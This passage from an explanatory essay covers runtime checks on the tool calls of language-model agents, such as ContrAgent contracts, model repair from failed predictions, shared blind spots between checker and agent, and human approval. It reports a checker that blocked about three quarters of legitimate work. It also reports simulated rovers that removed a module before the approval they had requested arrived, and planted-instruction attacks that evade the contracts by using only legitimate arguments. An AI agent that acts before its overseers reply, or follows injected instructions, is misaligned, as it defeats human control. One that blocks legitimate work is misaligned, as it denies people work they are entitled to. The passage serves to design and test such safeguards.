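The second language model was as safe as ContrAgent, but it blocked about three quarters of the legitimate work. With a weaker agent, the prompted procedure's safety score fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

The contracts did worse on recorded runs than in the live test, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models. Giving the monitor perfect information about the most influential fact raised this only to 75.4%, so almost none of the misses came from misreading that fact. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to missing contracts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test, the contracts caught 54.7% of 95 recorded unsafe runs. The recorded agents may have made subtler mistakes, but a clinic would be wise to base its plans on the lower figures.

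On a benchmark of planted instructions, replayed for 22 models, the contracts cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless work. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a clinic wouldn't have. Most of the attacks the contracts missed involved no malicious tool call. In the rest, every argument was a legitimate value, much as the husband's name is on a valid consent form.

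People inspected the contracts before these tests, and Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. The assumptions must also be about something visible in the tool calls, their results or the session's records. A contract could require a valid checksum, but it could not check whether another program will delete the copy tomorrow.

### Repairing the model from experience

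Several systems correct their models when a prediction fails. *WALL-E 2.0*, by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), lets an agent explore a game world and compares what happened with what a language model predicted. The language model then writes rules, such as that the agent can't make a tool without a table nearby, and turns them into code. The system keeps a small set of rules that together correct as many wrong predictions as possible. In a simulated household, the agent reached a 98% success rate after four rounds.

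The system predicts only whether an action will succeed or fail, on the grounds that everything else follows from that. This works for crafting tables, but in the clinic the system would count `delete(F)` as correctly predicted whenever the folder disappeared, and would never record the unreadable allergy list as an error.

*CASSANDRA*, by Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), also compares predicted and observed values, and it distinguishes preconditions that are too restrictive from those that are too permissive. A repair based on a wrong idea may happen to fit the case that prompted it, so the system accepts a repair only if it also improves predictions on other recorded cases. Both precautions would be useful in a clinic, where an entry that is too permissive is much more urgent to fix than one that is too restrictive.

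But learning from failed predictions requires failures, and no one should delete the only copy of an allergy list to learn what `delete` does. Once a checker is in place, its false permits are also easier to detect than its false blocks. A false permit is revealed only by the harm it causes, but a false block can persist indefinitely because it prevents the action that would have shown it to be a mistake. The clinic can avoid much of this problem by experimenting on a copy of its file system with invented patients, where deletions do no harm. It can't test disclosures this way, because the copy doesn't include the insurer's staff or Ms Lindqvist's husband.

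### Shared blind spots

Another precaution is to have several language models each write an entry for `delete`, and to block whatever any entry marks as harmful. Suppose there are three models, and each has a 10% chance of missing the dead links. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss them is 0.1%. If they all miss the same things, it is still 10%. Either way, false blocks increase, because the checker now includes every harm that any of the three models listed by mistake.

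Repeated attempts can agree and still be wrong, as the results of Djaffal and colleagues on simple games show. In 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game, three attempts produced equivalent models of the game, but only four of those combinations matched the reference. Claude Opus 5 produced three equivalent models for each of four games, and none matched the reference.

Different language models may also fail on the same cases. Agreement with the references varied more between games than between models, and all five models did poorly on the same two games. Djaffal and colleagues suspect that those games have several reasonable formalisations. The tests of everyday advice, such as the car wash question, are clearer evidence of a shared weakness, because most models did worst on the same kind of condition.

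The most serious overlap is between the extractor and the agent. A check is useful only in cases where the agent is about to do something wrong, so the extractor's average accuracy is the wrong number to look at:

```
P(harm gets through)  =  P(agent overlooks it) × P(extractor misses it, given that the agent overlooked it)
```

Suppose the agent overlooks a danger in 2% of tasks and the extractor misses 5% of dangers overall. If their errors are independent, harm gets through in 0.1% of tasks. But if the extractor misses half of the dangers the agent overlooked, harm gets through in 1%, and testing the extractor alone wouldn't reveal this overlap. Using the same language model for both jobs makes shared errors more likely. Using a model from another company may help less than expected, because the two models were probably trained on much of the same text.

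Sources that aren't language models are likely to make different errors from the agent's. The clinic could take the effects of `delete` from the tool's code, the links from a program that scans every chart, and the withdrawals of consent from a tick-box form. To measure how much the checker's errors still overlap with the agent's, it could collect cases in which the agent proposed something harmful and count how many the checker caught.

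### Handing over to a person

When a check can't reach a reliable verdict, the program can ask someone to decide. ContrAgent's contracts can specify this as the response to a violation. Huang and colleagues make approval from Earth a precondition of the action, and only a reply from Earth can establish it. A request for approval gives no protection unless the program waits for the answer. In all but one of 28,000 trials of a repair that needed approval, rovers under the permissive rule removed the module before the reply arrived. In about half of the trials, the answer would have been no.

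The agent may not have time to wait. A reply from Earth takes about five minutes, and Earth drops below the horizon a little over 15 minutes into the mission. If the rover asks too late, it stops and leaves the module where it is. Stopping is the right outcome for a repair, but not when a doctor needs to know an unconscious patient's allergies.

A human reviewer can also help only with the cases they receive. Nothing in the clinic's model marks the husband's request as unusual, so a checker that refers only uncertain cases would never refer this one. The clinic can instead require human review of every disclosure to a relative, whatever the model implies, and show the reviewer the whole file rather than the formal state. That rule depends only on the recipient's relationship to the patient. Reviewers could handle a few requests a week this way, but not thousands of deletions a day.
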